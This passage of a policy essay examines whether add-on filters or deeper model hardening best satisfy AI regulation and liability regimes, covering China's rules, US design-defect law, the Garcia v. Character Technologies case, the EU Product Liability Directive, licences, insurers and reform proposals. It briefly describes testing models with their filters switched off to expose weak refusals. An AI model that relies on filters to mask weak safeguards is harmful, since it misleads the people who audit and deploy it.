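However, a filter alone isn't enough, because companies must also check samples of their training data and reject any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. Those that build on another company's model must choose one registered with the authorities, which puts some pressure on the model's developer too.

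China's draft measures of April 2023 went further. A company that discovered forbidden output would have had to filter it, then retrain the model within three months to prevent it from recurring. This would have directly addressed the problem of companies patching a model and never repairing it. The final version dropped the deadline but kept retraining among the corrective measures. One can admire how the rule works without wanting to copy its purpose, since much of what China wants models to refuse is political.

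### What counts as a safer design?

Unlike regulators, courts mostly act after someone has been hurt. In the United States, a person injured by a product can often win by showing that a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the danger. The phrase comes from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. State laws differ, and Florida's supreme court decided in 2015 that plaintiffs don't have to prove that such a design existed. They can argue instead that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

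The Restatement also advises that a warning is no substitute for a reasonably safe design, so a chatbot's maker can't rely on a small-print warning that the chatbot can make mistakes. But a filter is part of the product's design, so this advice doesn't favor hardening over filters.

Suppose a developer could spend $2 million on further safety training. Without a filter, the training would prevent $5 million in injuries, so a court that weighs costs against benefits would probably find skipping it unreasonable. With a filter that independently stops 80% of the harm, the same training would prevent only $1 million in injuries, and skipping it looks reasonable. The developer can then cite the filter as a legal defence for not hardening its model. This is the right result if the filter does stop 80% of the harm, but the court may have little evidence of that except the developer's own tests.

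Cheap add-ons also make it harder to defend having no protection at all. In a 1932 case, *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Radios were cheap by then, and the court held the owner liable even though few other tug owners supplied them. A company that leaves a free moderation service switched off might be liable for similar reasons. So this branch of law strongly encourages add-ons, but encourages hardening mainly against the harm that add-ons miss.

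### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known American lawsuit to test these ideas never went to trial. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024, after months of intimate conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that made the app, its two founders and Google.

In May 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) to continue. The order treats the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. Garcia complained that the app didn't confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems and didn't let users exclude indecent content. She also complained that its characters imitated human mannerisms and insisted they were real people.

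The first group of complaints concerns missing add-ons, and only the second concerns how the characters behave, which may depend on the model's training. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study*, which takes Garcia's side, also describes a product with "few-to-no guardrails". A company that wanted to avoid a similar lawsuit would probably start with age checks and filters.

The ruling on Google matters more for hardening, because it shows how a claim can reach a company further up the supply chain. Under Florida law, a component supplier is liable if the component is defective and causes the harm, or if the supplier substantially helped integrate it into a product that became defective as a result. Garcia alleged that Google had built the original model and supplied technology and specialised computing. The judge found these allegations sufficient at that stage, but noted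 that merely using technology similar to what Google had published would not be enough.

This leaves developers with mixed incentives. A developer that sells the same API to everybody is harder to hold liable by the second route than one that helps a customer build a product, even though that help might make the product safer. Garcia also accused Google of knowingly assisting the app's makers, and the judge relied on allegations that Google's own employees had studied the dangers of its models. A strict product liability claim doesn't require the manufacturer to have known about the defect, so a nervous lawyer who responded by telling a developer not to test its models too closely would be giving bad advice.

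All of this assumed that Garcia's allegations were true, as judges must at that stage. In January 2026 the defendants agreed in principle to settle this and similar cases. Fortune (2026) reports that the terms were not disclosed and the filings contained no admission of liability. The court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). So no jury decided whether a safer design had been available, or whether a good filter would have been enough.

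The ruling has still been influential. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) cites it as evidence that courts are extending a design-based approach from social media to AI products. The law firm McGuireWoods counted over 2,200 active federal cases in the social media litigation in February 2026. Goldman is more sceptical in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He thinks early victories like Garcia's may give plaintiffs false hope, but he also raises the possibility that lawsuits will "overrun and extinguish the AI industry".

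In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day, and private plaintiffs filed five more complaints that week (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Until one of these cases produces a judgment on design, a developer can only guess how much a filter protects it in court. Burt and colleagues sensibly warn that guardrails leave companies exposed to legal claims, but no court has yet fully tested this.

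### Europe's new liability law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is clearer about who pays. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that go on the market after that date, so no court has applied it yet. It covers software and AI, whether installed or used over the internet. A product is defective if it doesn't provide "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Injured people don't have to show that the manufacturer was careless.

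Liability under the directive depends on the result, so a manufacturer with an excellent filter is still liable if its product was defective and hurt someone. The directive also covers makers of defective components, so an injured customer could in principle sue both the company that sold a chatbot and the developer of its model. A contract can't take away this right to sue. A manufacturer that controls a product's updates also remains responsible for defects that arise later, which gives it a reason to keep repairing the product, as the Cyber Resilience Act does.

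The directive has large gaps, though. It covers death, injury, recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not a customer's purely financial losses from bad advice. It doesn't treat information as a product, so companies will probably argue that a chatbot's dangerous answer is just information, much as the Florida judge separated design from ideas. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product is liable for the software's defects, but the volunteer who wrote it isn't. It isn't settled how the exemption applies to an open-weight model from a large technology company.

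### Licences and indemnities

Contracts can shift the loss again. In the model cards for several of its downloadable Llama models, Meta states that the models are "not designed to be deployed in isolation" and that deployers should add safety guardrails as required. This is good advice, but the Llama licence also provides the models without warranties and requires deployers to cover Meta's losses if a third party sues Meta over their use of the models.

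The legal risk therefore falls on the small deployer that adds a filter, even though Meta has the training data and the largest budget for hardening. The deployer could in theory harden the model itself, but few small firms could do this as well as Meta. In Europe the injured person could still try to sue Meta, but Meta could then try to recover any damages it paid from the deployer under the licence.

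Copyright indemnities work almost the opposite way. In 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers sued over the output of its Copilot assistants, and to pay any damages, provided they had used the "guardrails and content filters" built into the products. OpenAI's business terms similarly withdraw protection from customers who disable or ignore its safety features. The customer has to keep an add-on running, but if the model copies protected text too often, the indemnity gets expensive for the large company that offered it, which can improve the model or put pressure on whoever trained it.

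This arrangement encourages hardening better than Meta's does, but it covers only intellectual property. It would not help the retailer whose chatbot told a customer to mix bleach and ammonia. Technology companies can estimate what a copyright claim might cost them, but they seem much less willing to take on the cost of injuries.

### Insurers

Insurers that filled that gap would have good reasons to find out which products are safe, but many are trying to avoid filling it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for January 2026 that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for several kinds of professional policy.

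An exclusion makes the deployer bear more of its own losses, which should make it more careful, but only if it notices the clause and has enough assets at stake. A company with $10 million in assets that causes $1 billion in harm can pay for only 1% of it. In the earlier toy model, that company would ignore 99% of the damage when choosing its safety spending.

AIUC-1 is a certificate meant to make AI agents insurable. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up founded to combine standards with insurance, developed it for companies to show to customers and insurers. It requires technical and organisational controls and repeated testing by outsiders. The testing makes it better than a checklist, because a filter that doesn't work should fail. But it certifies the finished agent, so a company can pass by adding filters to a weak model.

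How deployers are rewarded for safety matters as much as how they are tested. A certificate rewards them only for passing. If an insurer lowered its premium for each measured improvement, deployers would save money with every one. Insurers price drivers' risk this way using data from millions of past accidents, but they have few AI injuries from which to calculate a price.

### Where a filter is enough

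The table gives a judgement about each source of pressure. "Filter" here means any add-on that checks inputs or outputs.

| Source of pressure | Whom it binds | What it demands | Is a filter alone enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Developers of the most capable models | Acceptable risk, even under attack | Possibly for hosted models, never for published weights |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Mostly the company that builds the system | Risk reduced by design where feasible | Possibly, for some risks |
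| SB 53 | Large developers | A published plan that they follow | Yes, if the plan relies on one |
| SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | A protocol and crisis referrals | Largely |
| China's standard | Public services | Keyword lists, data checks and test scores | No, but it can do much of the work |
| American design law | Sellers and some component makers | A reasonably safe design | Yes, if more hardening wasn't worth its cost |
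| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of products and components | The safety people may expect | Only if the product is safe with it |
| Llama cards and licence | Deployers | Added guardrails, and payment of Meta's claims | Yes for the guardrails, no for the payment |
| Copyright indemnities | Business customers | Filters left on | Mostly |
| AIUC-1 | Companies that sell AI agents | Controls and outside tests | Not the organisational part, but it can pass the tests |

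SB 243 and China's refusal test set the clearest tests for an add-on to pass. They also apply mainly to the company nearest the user, and in the economic model of rules that backfire, a minimum standard that binds only that company can lead the developer to do less. The EU directive does the most, at least as written, to put the loss on a party that can harden the model. Of these measures, only the EU code makes developers show regulators how much of a product's safety depends on its add-ons.

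### Proposals for change

Amodei's November 2026 outline for American legislation has five parts: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. The first three bear most directly on hardening. He notes that a White House accord had already called for the whole industry to take steps similar to embedding evaluators.

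Outside testing would encourage hardening only if testers could turn the filters off. SecureBio found the weak refusals in an early GPT-6.2 Astra because OpenAI let it test the model without filters. A tester with access only to the finished product would have given the model a perfect score on that test. An evaluator working inside a company could ask for the unfiltered model at any time, which is probably a better safeguard than one scheduled test before release.

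Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that the outline had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. When Amodei made a similar proposal in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance, or was using frightening scenarios as marketing. The first accusation has some merit, because a rich company can afford audits that would ruin a smaller competitor. SB 53 reduces this problem by applying its main duties only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, and a federal law could do the same.

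Officials with the power to stop a release may demand too much, because they will take more blame for a disaster than for a useful product that arrives late. Anthropic's June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for the government to have the power to stop or discourage releases that carried a serious danger of catastrophe, but also warned against heavy-handed powers. Amodei's outline also concerns frontier developers, so it would do little about a bank that chooses a poorly hardened model because it has bought a filter.

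Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models when someone misuses them. The senators argue that this would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks. Developers would be liable whatever mix of hardening and filters they used. But a developer could be punished for misuse it could not realistically prevent, and might respond by refusing legitimate security work. Liability would also do little to deter a company too small to pay, unless the law required insurance, which few insurers want to sell.

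Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) proposes a legal duty of care for chatbot companies, in place of voluntary commitments. A general duty would be harder to satisfy with a single filter than SB 243's protocol requirement is, because a court could ask what else the company should have done. But companies wouldn't know in advance which precautions were enough, and a small firm might respond by withdrawing a useful product.

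A more modest reform would extend the EU code's comparison to business customers by requiring developers to give them two safety scores for each model, one with the developer's filters on and one with them off. The retailer could then see what it would be relying on if its own filter failed, and developers could compete on the score without filters. Developers may object that attackers would learn which models depend most on their filters. They could share the scores in confidence, but outsiders would then find it harder to check them.
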